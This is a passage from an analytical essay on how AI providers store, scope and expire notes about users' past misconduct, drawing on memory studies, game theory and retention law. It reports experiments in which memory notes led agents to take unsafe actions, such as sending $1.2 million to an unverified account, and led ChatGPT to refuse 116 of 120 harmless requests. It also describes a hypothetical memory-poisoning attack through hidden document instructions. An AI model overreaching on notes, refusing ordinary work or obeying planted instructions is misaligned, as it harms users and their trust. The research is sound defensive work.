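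The assistant has an advantage over a classifier when the meaning of a request depends on the conversation around it. It can read the recruiter's instructions together with the CVs, or ask the April user how large their cupboard is. The gap has narrowed, since some of Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models. But a filter that can only allow or block a response still has fewer options than an assistant that can decide what to include.

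The pesticide example shows the drawback of this, since the best response to a user with one flag was a partial answer. A filter that could only allow or block would have to refuse, and would lose the benefit of the partial answer. A model without the record would treat the user like someone with no flags and give the full answer, which is the worst of the three responses. Only a system that combines the record with the model's judgement would choose the partial answer.

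The earlier calculations showed, though, that a record should change the model's answer to only a narrow range of requests. The model also doesn't need a record for suspending users or reporting them to the police, because those decisions belong to people who can look at more than one conversation and whom the user can ask to reconsider. The provider should therefore keep the record, but the model should answer most requests based on the current conversation alone.

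The exception is an ambiguous request that could do serious harm and closely resembles something in the file. For such a request, the provider can give the model a short note about the relevant conduct, much as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. If the April user went from asking about storing cleaning products to asking about producing more of the gas, the software could add a note that the account had repeatedly sought a hazardous chemical in March. The note should leave out the warning or ban that followed, because a sanction reflects the provider's decision and gives the model little information about what the user did.

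## Writing a note that the assistant will read

When a provider gives the model a note about a user's earlier conduct, it usually leaves out the conversation behind it, so the model can't detect exaggerations or important omissions. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, show how one company tries to control such notes.

### What OpenAI reports about its safety summaries

A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes these short, temporary notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI doesn't specify how long it keeps them. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should take it into account.

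OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by refusing dangerous details or steering the user towards something safer. Because the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, the March request for a hazardous chemical would presumably lead to a summary only if the user showed signs of wanting to hurt someone. The insult and the false job title would not be enough to prompt a summary.

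OpenAI tested the system on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the risk emerged across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe responses to 91%, or from 10% to 15%. It also doesn't separate the effect of the notes from that of the extra training. Safe responses also improved within single long conversations, where the model can see the earlier messages without notes.

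OpenAI also graded the notes. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that two-thirds of the notes score 4 and the rest score 5, in which case small slips are common and serious errors are rare, or that about five in six score 5 and the rest score 1. The difference would matter a great deal for a record of misconduct, because a mistaken note leads the model to suspect an innocent person. A mistaken note about self-harm may only lead it to offer a helpline number that nobody needs.

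The published figures don't include how often the notes make ChatGPT too cautious. OpenAI compared everyday chats with and without summaries, and found similar quality and no meaningful preference among users. That is reassuring about requests like the cover letter, but less informative about harmless requests that resemble the danger in the note, such as a question about sharpening kitchen knives from someone who once wrote angrily about a neighbour. Few everyday chats are like that, so an average would hardly show excess caution in them.

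### How a note outgrows the conversation

A relevant, accurate note can still do damage if the model applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They had AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, complete a harmless job for a user and write a note about it. They then gave each model its own note in a new session, with a task that the note should not have affected. They tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6.

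Liang and colleagues define the problem in terms of scope. Let *H* be the history of the earlier conversation, *m* the memory of it and π the assistant that later reads the memory. Then:

- sc(*H*) is the set of situations in which what the assistant learned from the conversation is warranted.
- sc(*m*) is the set of situations that the memory covers, as worded.
- sc_π(*m*) is the set of situations in which the assistant actually acts on the memory.

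A note is too broad if sc(*m*) includes situations outside sc(*H*). If the assistant acts on the note in one of those situations, the error is in how the note was written. The assistant may also act on a note in a situation outside both sc(*H*) and sc(*m*). The wording already excluded that situation, so the error is in how the assistant applied the note.

Suppose a note about the March conversation reads "be careful with this user's questions about chemicals". If the assistant then refuses to explain a school chemistry experiment, the note's writer is to blame. But if the note covers only requests to make toxic substances and the assistant is still grudging when it helps with a cover letter, rewording the note may not help.

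A raw transcript can't be too broad in this sense, because it is the history itself, but a note can easily lose the context that limited it. If an assistant applies such a note exactly as worded, its error rate equals the share of later requests that fall outside the original context. If 2% of the March user's later requests concern toxic chemicals, a note that covers everything the user does is wrongly applied to the other 98%.

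In the main experiment, a user asked the agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. In one session, "Go ahead, no need to check with me" became a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers later asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied them in all ten runs with the note and in none of the runs without it.

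A model acting as judge compared 599 of these permission notes with the original instructions. Its five-level scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions affecting other people. It rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

These notes were based on something the user really said, so checking a note against the conversation is not enough. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the ChatGPT memories they examined were directly grounded in the user's context, which they took as a sign of faithful representation. A permission note could pass the same test, because the user did say not to ask, but it would still mislead the assistant if it left out that the user was talking about an old file.

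The table gives the share of runs in which each Claude model took an unsafe action on 100 simulated everyday tasks with high stakes, such as cancelling a care visit.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

For three of the models, the note did far more damage than the transcript it came from. Storing short extracts of what the user wrote instead of a summary may not avoid the problem, because transcripts also raised the rate in every model, and they sometimes did as much harm as notes in tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions. A transcript of misconduct would also show the model the insults and the forbidden request again.

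Narrower wording helped only a little. Notes in the three lowest levels of the judge's scale still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, against 86% for notes at the highest level. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, and only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% of theirs. Its notes still affected unrelated tasks in most of the experiments. So a reviewer can't conclude from a note's narrow wording that the model will apply it narrowly.

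### From harmless conversations to misconduct

The result closest to a grievance comes from a different set of notes. Users told the model about a setback caused by lax feedback, such as failing an exam after teachers had let vague work pass, and said they were tired of reassurance. The model wrote a note about this and, in a later session, reviewed 40 arguments that two models had judged sound, each presented as the user's own work.

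Without a note, the Claude models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of the sound arguments. With notes from users who wanted strict feedback, the rate rose to 65% for Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 became only slightly more critical. Without a note, Opus 4.7 praised a business argument for rejecting a false choice between old and new customers, but after reading the notes it called the same move a straw man. Fable 5 had barely reacted to the permission notes, so a model that handles one kind of note well may handle another badly.

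The earlier conversations in all these experiments were benign, so applying the results to notes about jailbreak attempts, lies or abuse is an inference. It is reasonable in that the model treated someone's good work worse because of text about an earlier episode. But these users had asked for criticism, and about 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating their work. A misconduct note contains no request from the user for harsh treatment, which could make its effect weaker. The effect could also be stronger, because companies train models to react to signs of danger.

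The researchers also scripted the conversations and chose later tasks that lay outside the scope of the notes. Their percentages show what can happen, but not how often it happens to real users. No published experiment appears to have given an assistant a note about a user's past misconduct and then measured its help with unrelated requests, though the nearest tests each cover part of the question.

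In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) tested ChatGPT within single conversations. In 30 of them, he uploaded a watermarked property photo and asked ChatGPT to remove the text, then to recreate the room. It refused both requests. He then asked for pictures of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, and ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests. In ten conversations without the photo, it refused none of 40 such requests. It wrote a Python function whenever he asked, and starting a new chat restored its ability to make pictures.

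This is a striking case of overgeneralization from a refused request, but it involved one researcher, one product and a single day in November 2025. The comparison conversations lacked both the photo and the refused request, so either could have caused the later refusals. Text requests still worked, which suggests a fault in how the software handled images more than a general distrust of the user. The case also didn't involve a note passed from one conversation to another.

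Yildirim (2026), *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested a format closer to a note, though with a different sensitive fact. The study put a short biography in front of 176 tasks and sometimes added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On the harmless versions of the tasks, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 62% with no biography to 56% with an ordinary one and 52% with the added sentence. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 60% to 51% to 45%. More than half of each drop came from the ordinary biography, which mentioned only an office job and some hobbies. Across the whole study, the effects of the disclosure were modest, and some were not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Since even neutral information about a user can make a model less helpful, a misconduct note may reduce helpfulness regardless of what it says.

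There is also evidence that a model's view of the user can affect refusals directly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly altered the part of three small open models' internal activity that represents what each model has inferred about the user. When they changed the inferred intent, the models' refusals changed although the request stayed the same. A note that describes someone's character could plausibly act on the same representation, but the study did not test notes.

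Experiments with games between AI agents suggest something similar. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that agents with a long history of play cooperated less than those with a short one, and that the content of their memory mattered more than its length. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that agents in a point-sharing game extended what they had learned about a group to strangers with the same label, but that an individual's own record could override the label. By analogy, a note calling a user a "jailbreaker" might lead the model to treat them like its general idea of a jailbreaker, and a specific account of what they did might prevent this. However, these findings may not apply to an assistant helping with a cover letter, since it has no points to lose.

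### Memories used where they don't belong

PersistBench, the set of tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, measures how often ordinary memories affect answers to unrelated requests. Each of its 500 cases has a request and 4 to 16 memories about a user. In 200 cases, the memories concern a different part of the user's life and should not affect the answer. Another 200 test whether the model defers to the user's stored beliefs when it should be objective. The remaining 100 can't be answered well without using a memory, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring every memory.

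The median model failed on 53% of the cases with unrelated memories and about 97% of those with stored beliefs. The results for unrelated memories ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. These rates are higher than users would normally experience. The researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail, and when they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. A model also failed a case if any one of three replies went wrong. If every reply carried the same independent risk of 22%, the chance of at least one failure in three would be

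1 − (1 − 0.22)^3 ≈ 53%

Models often brought in an irrelevant memory when it shared a broad theme or a phrase with the request. A note that the March user "claimed to be an industrial chemist" shares the theme of work with a request for a cover letter. Leaving the job out of the note removes that connection.

Models also wrongly applied a user's characteristics to other people in the request in 45% of the cases that tested for this. If the March user asks for help writing a reference for a colleague, a note about the user might make the assistant suspicious of the colleague. That would break the condition that caution should not extend to other people.

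The opposite risk is that a memory leads the assistant to trust a user too much. Models failed on an average of 92% of the stored-belief cases that involved a user's claimed expertise. An assistant's ordinary memory might record the March claim as a fact, "the user is an industrial chemist", and the assistant would then trust the user more in later chats because of the lie. Software that writes memories should therefore store an unverified job as something the user said, or leave it out if the user mentioned it only to get past a refusal.

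Pulipaka and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced the failures, but also stopped models from using helpful memories. A prompt generated by an automated search struck a better balance by having the model sort memories as directly relevant, contextually relevant or irrelevant.

They also tried withholding memories from the model. One method scored how close each memory was in meaning to the request and passed on only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut failures with unrelated memories from 50% to 0%, but failures on cases that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose which memories to pass on, failures with unrelated memories fell only to 31%, but failures on cases that needed a memory rose much less.

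A 97% failure rate would make memory pointless for preferences such as a vegetarian diet, but a strict filter is more acceptable for misconduct notes. If the filter wrongly withholds a note, the model treats the user as a stranger and still refuses anything it would refuse anyone. If the filter wrongly passes a note on, the user may get a worse answer to an ordinary request.

### Three notes about one conversation

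The March conversation could produce very different notes. The shortest might be:

> The user is manipulative.

The word covers everything the user does, including the cover letter, so the note is too broad. It also makes innocent details look like tactics. If the April user explains that there is a toddler in the house, the model can treat the explanation as another ploy.

The note also does little for safety, because it doesn't record what the user wanted. If the user asks for the same chemical in May under a different name, the model can't compare the new request with the earlier one. It can only be wary of the user in general, and a careful user will write requests that raise little suspicion.

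A bare account of the event is better:

> The user asked how to make a hazardous chemical and kept asking after refusals.

This note doesn't mention honesty or employment, so it should hardly affect the cover letter. It is more likely to affect the storage question, because both concern dangerous chemicals and the note has no date and no limit on its use. A cautious model might refuse to say which cleaning products to keep apart, even though the advice adds so little danger that a flag should not cause a refusal.

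The note also doesn't show whether the user asked yesterday or two years ago, or how certain the record is. It leaves out, for example, that someone else may have been using the account.

A fuller note can record these things separately:

| Field | Content | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone using this account asked how to make the named chemical and reworded the request several times after refusals | The model |
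| Date | 12 March 2026, in one conversation | The model |
| Confidence | High that the account sent the messages; sender's identity and purpose unknown | The model |
| Scope | Requests to make or release this chemical or similar toxic substances | The filter, then the model |
| Source | The user's own messages; link to the flagged chat | Reviewers |
| Expiry | A fixed deletion date | The storage software |

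With this note, the filter should keep the March conversation out of the cover letter. It can also keep it out of the answer about storage, because the basic safety advice is the same for everyone. If the user then asks how to produce more of the toxic gas, the request falls within the note's scope, so the filter passes the note to the model. The model then has enough detail to recognise a reworded version of the March request.

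A note needs separate confidence ratings for what the user did in the messages and for the user's purpose. The "Confidence = high" label in Johann Rehberger's ChatGPT profile was probably accurate about what he had done, but a model could easily read it as confidence that he meant harm.

A provider could also state how many people with a similar record turn out to be harmless, which was five out of six in the pesticide example. This might stop a model from treating a flag as proof of malice, although nobody seems to have tested whether models give such figures the right weight.

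The event field leaves out the insult and contains no advice such as "be careful with this user". Liang and colleagues found that many of the notes they studied turned one episode into a standing instruction. They suggest training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence when the stakes are high, and to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave a permission. They also suggest storing each memory with its scope, but they did not test any of these remedies. They recommend checking what models do with a note as well as how it reads, because even notes that looked narrow affected later behaviour.

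### Keeping the limits outside the model

If a note includes the instruction "use only for requests about toxic substances," the model may still use it for other requests. Microsoft argues in its guidance on protecting AI memory that software with fixed rules should control access to memories, because instructions to a model are not a reliable security boundary. For a misconduct note, the filter should therefore check the scope field and pass the note to the model only when the request falls within that scope.

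Even an imperfect filter can help a lot. Suppose a model that always receives the note gives a worse answer to 20% of unrelated requests. Over 500 such requests, the user gets 100 worse answers. If the filter withholds the note for 99% of those requests, the model receives it for only five, and at the same 20% rate the user gets one worse answer.

A filter that uses another model to judge relevance can make the same mistakes as the assistant, as the modest results of model-based filtering in PersistBench suggest. But software can enforce some limits without any judgement. It can delete a note on its expiry date, keep it out of other accounts, refuse to load a note without a source, and withhold all misconduct notes where they have no use, such as in a tool that only checks spelling.

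Microsoft wrote the five principles in its guidance mainly to stop attackers from planting false memories. In its hypothetical example, a shared document contains hidden instructions for the assistant. Nothing happens when the user opens the document, but days later an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves a memory that causes it to send the user's schedule to the attacker. In principle, an attacker could use the same method to make the assistant falsely record that the document's reader had asked for help with a weapon.

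To prevent this kind of attack, Microsoft wants systems to establish where a memory came from before saving it. When the memory is about misconduct, the most important distinction is between what the user wrote and what the user pasted, uploaded or asked the assistant to read. If the recruiter's story about a ban for "cyber abuse" is true, a reviewer could have seen from a source field that the hacking terms came from pasted CVs.

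Under the same principle, a memory should reflect the user's legitimate intent. This works for a dietary preference but can't apply to a misconduct record, since few people want an assistant to remember that they tried to get round its rules. The record needs another justification, such as a specific risk that the note would help prevent. If the provider can't name a type of request that the note would affect, it has no reason to write one for the model.

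Microsoft also treats the risk of a memory as something to assess each time it is used. A memory that was safe to store may have since become outdated or misleading, so the system should check its relevance, its age and any signs of tampering before passing it to the model. In the April case, a note that was accurate in March could become misleading if the user later proved that a relative had sent the messages. The provider would then have to correct or remove every copy, including any summary the assistant had written from the note.

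Such corrections depend on good records. Microsoft wants security teams to be able to see what changed in a memory, when, why and from what source. Its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant writes memory updates to an organisation's audit log, and the company eventually aims to trace how each memory affected later conversations. A reviewer could then find out which answers a false misconduct note had affected. This tracing would also require the provider to keep more data about the user, so access to the log should be at least as restricted as access to the note.

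The remaining principle, that users should be able to review, edit and delete what the system remembers, can apply only partly to misconduct notes, because a malicious user would delete them at once. A provider can still show the user the note and let them add a reply, which the model receives with the note. A reply such as "My brother used my laptop that night" is easy to invent, and the model need not accept it. But it shows that the user disputes the record, and it gives a human reviewer something to check. The user can also see the note's scope and expiry date, and complain if the assistant brings up the misconduct during an unrelated task, such as writing a cover letter.

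## When the record should expire

A note about a user's misconduct, even an accurate and narrowly worded one, can do harm if nobody ever deletes it. People change, accounts change hands, and some notes were wrong from the start. An expiry date limits the damage in all three cases, but if the date comes too soon, the record is no use against someone willing to wait for it to expire.

### How errors add up

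Suppose the provider's software wrongly creates a misconduct record in one of every 1,000 conversations with harmless users. If each conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance that an innocent user gets at least one false flag in 1,000 conversations is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Someone who opens three chats a day reaches that point in under a year, and these products are meant to be used for much longer. Ireri quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looking forward to AI systems that get to know people over their whole lives.

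If records are permanent, a flag eventually shows little more than how much someone has used the assistant. After 1,000 conversations, 63% of non-malicious users would have one, so even if every malicious user had one too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6.

If records instead expire after 30 days, only this user's last 90 or so conversations count. The chance that an innocent user has a current flag is then about 9%, and it stays there however long they keep using the product.

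Real errors cluster, so the 63% is probably too high for the average user, but people whose work looks suspicious will reach that figure much sooner.

### Forgiveness in a repeated game

Game theorists have used a game called the *repeated prisoner's dilemma* to study how long to hold a bad act against someone. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but over many rounds cooperating can score more because each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

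The strategy closest to a permanent misconduct record is permanent retaliation, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. *Tit for tat* is milder, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, according to *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015).

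Both strategies do badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another accident can leave both defecting every time. In the long run, according to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, they do no better than two players who toss a coin each round, who would average 2.25 points. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the damage is severe even when mistakes are extremely rare.

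Permanent retaliation never recovers from a mistake. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns, as they do in a chat, and found that errors inevitably turn this strategy into one that always defects. The most successful strategy quickly returned to cooperation after a mistake without letting defectors exploit it too much. Similarly, Dal Bó and Pujals (2012) found in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones when players are patient and rarely make mistakes.

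A player can also make a mistake in observing the other player's move. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) cites work showing that such monitoring errors make tit for tat much less effective. A false flag is this kind of error, because the software recorded a defection when the user did nothing wrong.

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. *Generous tit for tat* always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after a defection. If *q* is too large, the other player does better by exploiting this generosity. The payoffs are *T* = 5 points for defecting alone, *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for mutual defection and *S* = 0 for cooperating alone.

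Suppose the other player defects once and then cooperates again. The defection earns *T* instead of *R*, a gain of 2 points. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the other player *R* − *S*, or 3 points. Defecting once doesn't pay as long as

*T* − *R* ≤ (1 − *q*)(*R* − *S*), which gives *q* ≤ (2*R* − *S* − *T*) / (*R* − *S*) = 1/3

A player who defects every time gets *T* when the generous player forgives and *P* otherwise. This is no better than steady cooperation as long as

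*qT* + (1 − *q*)*P* ≤ *R*, which gives *q* ≤ (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*) = 1/2

To prevent both kinds of exploitation, *q* can't exceed the lower of the two limits, so a player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliatory moves on average before both players cooperate again. The chance that they are still retaliating ten rounds later is under 2%.

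The same figure emerged from a computer experiment that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992. They started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit for tat, and let the strategies that scored well become more common. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe it, the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to win at first, but the near copy of tit for tat then took over. Much later, a more generous strategy, which forgave about a third of defections, replaced all the others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that generosity can also win in a simplified version with three strategies, if it stays below a maximum and the starting mix is suitable.

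### Where the game fits an assistant poorly

The one-in-three rate depends on the payoffs. If defecting alone earned 4 points instead of 5, both limits would rise to two-thirds. Generous tit for tat also isn't always the best strategy. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that another strategy outperforms it by repeating its last move after a good result and changing it after a bad one. A designer therefore shouldn't tell an assistant to overlook every third jailbreak attempt.

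The calculation also assumes that retaliation hurts. A user who can open a new account in five minutes loses little when an assistant becomes more cautious. If retaliation took 1 point from the other player instead of 3, that player would gain from a single defection even against someone who never forgave.

In the game, a player who trusts wrongly loses a few points and can win them back. If an assistant wrongly trusts someone with a poison recipe, a third person is harmed, perhaps permanently. An assistant also has no reason to forgive at random, which would treat two people differently for the same conduct. An expiry date gives everyone the same terms, and users can know them in advance.

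The provider should set the expiry date in software, because models differ widely in how often they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, and GPT-4o Mini, an older small model from OpenAI, 50.3%. These rates don't show how the models treat users, but they suggest that a model's willingness to forgive could change sharply with an update.

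Game theory also gives a reason not to forget too quickly. Someone who sees only the last move can't tell whether a bad one was a single mistake or a habit. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* reports that, when players give up little by cooperating compared with the benefits, the share of strategies that sustain cooperation grows with the number of rounds players can remember.

### Giving old evidence less weight

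A record doesn't have to count fully until its last day and then vanish. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to let evidence fade, designed for online markets where strangers rate each other. If a seller has *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones, the estimated chance that the next sale goes well is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With seven good ratings and one bad one, the formula gives 8/10, or 80%. But it counts a rating from ten years ago as much as one from yesterday. As ElSalamouny (2009) explains, the basic model assumes that a person's behaviour follows a fixed probability.

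Jøsang and Ismail drop that assumption by adding a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. When a new rating arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by this factor and then adds the new rating. Old ratings keep their full weight if the factor is 1, and only the latest rating counts if it is 0. The system needs to store only the two running totals, so it can discard the individual ratings. Doing this with a misconduct record would be good for privacy but leave a reviewer with nothing to check.

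Good ratings fade as well, which protects against people who build a reputation in order to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. Suppose a seller has 100 good ratings followed by five bad ones. The estimate is still 94% without forgetting, but 58% with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

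An assistant can't simply copy this system, because a good conversation about cover letters shows nothing about how the user would treat a request for poison. But it can let a flag fade in a similar way. In the pesticide example, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 20 and raised the chance that a user was malicious from 1% to 17%. Suppose the logarithm of that ratio halves every 30 days. After *t* days the ratio is

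20^(2^(−*t*/30))

The logarithm is the right thing to halve because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Halving the logarithm therefore makes the flag count as half as much evidence. Repeatedly halving the ratio itself would bring it below 1 after five months, making an old flag count as evidence of innocence.

| Age of flag | Likelihood ratio | Chance of malice |
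|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 17% |
| 10 days | 10.8 | 9.8% |
| 30 days | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 60 days | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| 90 days | 1.5 | 1.4% |

The estimate falls below the 10% refusal threshold from that example after about ten days. From then on, the user should get the same full answer as a stranger. After 90 days the flag hardly changes the estimate, and the provider can delete the model's note.

For the April question about storing cleaning products, the estimate falls from about 2% to 0.4% in the first month.

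The 30-day half-life is invented. A provider could estimate a real one by checking how often users with flags of different ages turn out to be malicious, compared with users who make the same requests and have no flag.

### What should lengthen or shorten the period

The record should last longer when the possible harm is more severe, even if the half-life stays the same. If the possible harm is 49 times the benefit instead of nine times, the refusal threshold falls to 2%, and the same flag matters for about 63 days. The period should depend on the harm the next request could do, not on how shocking the old one was, because a crude request for something easy to find may look worse than a polite request for something lethal.

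Repeated flags also lengthen this period, by an amount that depends on how the flags are related. Two independent flags from around the same date double the logarithm of the ratio, which adds one half-life, so the user stays above the 10% threshold for about 40 days instead of 10. If the second flag has a ratio of only 3, because the same habit or job caused both, the period is about 23 days. Several versions of one request in a single evening, as in the March conversation, should add little.

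Later good conduct shortens the period only if a malicious user would probably have behaved differently. If a user was flagged for a request about chemicals, fifty later requests for help with spreadsheets are not evidence of harmlessness, because a malicious user might make them too. Suppose, however, that half of flagged malicious users would try again within a month of regular use, compared with 5% of flagged harmless users. A month without a new attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which alone would lower the estimated probability that the user is malicious from 17% to just under 10%. If the provider measured its half-life on users who stayed out of trouble, the half-life already includes this evidence, and the provider shouldn't count it again.

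The record should expire as soon as an innocent explanation is confirmed, such as that a thief had control of the account or that the user works for a company that tests AI systems. An explanation that nobody can check should only prompt a review.

An apology should hardly change when a record about a toxic chemical expires. But a record of insults is useful only for responding to further abuse, so an apology followed by a few civil conversations is enough reason to delete it.

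### Offenders who wait

A patient offender can plan around a fixed expiry date. Suppose a provider blocks every attempt after the fifth and deletes the user's record after 30 days. A user who repeatedly makes five attempts and then waits for the record to expire can make 100 attempts in about 19 months. If records last a year, 100 attempts take 19 years.

This is a good argument for longer records where new accounts are hard to get, for example because the provider checks identity documents. Where anyone can sign up with a new email address, an offender can open another account instead of waiting for the record to expire. Jøsang and Ismail pointed out the same weakness in online markets, where a dishonest trader can change names and start again.

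Some risks also become clear only over time, as OpenAI points out. If records of the early signs expire after a month, nobody can connect those signs with later ones.

Economists have found reasons to keep bad records for a long time, though not for ever. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's *Memory and Markets* models a market in which sellers' quality changes and buyers leave feedback. When average quality is low, keeping unlimited records eventually causes trade to break down. Deleting some records encourages buyers to try sellers they would otherwise avoid, which can keep the market going. In their model, the best policy is to delete good records fairly early and bad ones fairly late.

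An assistant that refuses a flagged user's questions for years has a similar problem of lost information, since it gets few chances to see that the user has changed. The comparison is loose, though, because users aren't selling anything and the model doesn't depend on their business.

The provider can respond to users who wait months between attempts without having the model treat them warily for years. It can delete the model's note after, say, 90 days, so that the old attempt stops affecting the user's conversations, and keep a restricted entry in the account file for longer. If the user makes a similar attempt six months later, the software can match the two and give the model a new note.

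Some conduct justifies a lasting ban. A user who produces sexual images of children, or who asks for help with a specific plan to kill someone, has given much stronger evidence than a single flag, and the possible harm is extreme. A provider that let the user back after a fixed period would be accepting that risk mainly to give one person access to a product. Even so, a person should make the decision to ban someone permanently, and the user should be able to challenge it later, because a mistaken ban would otherwise never end. To enforce the ban, the provider may need to keep only an identifier and the reason, not all of the user's conversations.

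### Spent convictions

Criminal law has a similar problem, with stronger evidence and more at stake. In England and Wales, under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become *spent* after a set period. For most jobs, the person then doesn't have to disclose the conviction when an employer asks.

Under the rules that took effect in October 2023, an adult's conviction that led to a fine becomes spent after a year. A prison sentence of up to one year becomes spent a year after it ends. The wait is four years after a sentence of more than one year and up to four, and seven years after most longer sentences. Life sentences never become spent, and neither do sentences of more than four years for certain serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences. A new conviction during the waiting period can delay the date.

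The law therefore lets convictions expire for most people but makes them permanent for a few. Expiry limits how others can use a conviction but does not erase it. The police keep the record, and employers filling certain posts, such as jobs with children, may still learn of some spent convictions. Similarly, an AI provider can store a record of misconduct but limit the model's use of it.

These periods are a poor guide to how many months an assistant's record should last. A conviction follows a guilty plea or a trial in which the defendant could answer the evidence, but a misconduct record may exist only because a classifier flagged one message, and the user may never learn of the record. Weaker evidence and less chance to dispute it are both reasons for a shorter period.

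People also benefit from limits that no law sets. Ireri observes that hardly anyone knows us for our whole lives, which limits the influence any one person can have over us. A user who changes jobs or moves to another town leaves behind most of the people who remember their misconduct, but may keep the same chatbot account.

### How long providers keep flagged conversations

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It may keep chats longer to comply with the law, resolve disputes or combat violations. Anthropic gives the same two-year and seven-year limits for its business products, where flagged incognito chats are exempt from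 automatic deletion.

These limits are much longer than the periods in the pesticide example. Even if a flag's half-life were a year instead of 30 days, a ratio of 20 would fall to about 2 after two years and to 1.02 after seven, which is too close to 1 to be useful for judging a new request.

The provider may have other reasons to keep the data, such as testing its classifiers, answering a complaint or tracing a group that uses many accounts. Those reasons don't require the assistant to see the data, and they don't explain why a score should last up to five years longer than the text. Once the text is gone, a reviewer can see that a classifier rated a message as dangerous but can't check whether the rating was right, even if the provider still uses it against the user.

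Because OpenAI gives no number of days for its safety summaries, users can't tell when a mistaken one will stop affecting them.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't set a number of days either. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to store it in identifiable form only as long as they need it for their purposes. Under Article 13, they must tell people how long they will store the data or, if that isn't possible, how they will decide.

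These rules require a provider to know what a misconduct record is for. "Safety" is too vague a purpose to determine when the record is no longer needed. If the purpose is to recognise further attempts to get a particular chemical, the provider can check how often old records still help with this and delete them when they don't.

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. The March user might be able to have a note that they "lied about being a chemist" corrected, since the assistant had no evidence of a lie. If the user disputes a record's accuracy, Article 18 can require the provider to restrict use of the record while checking it.

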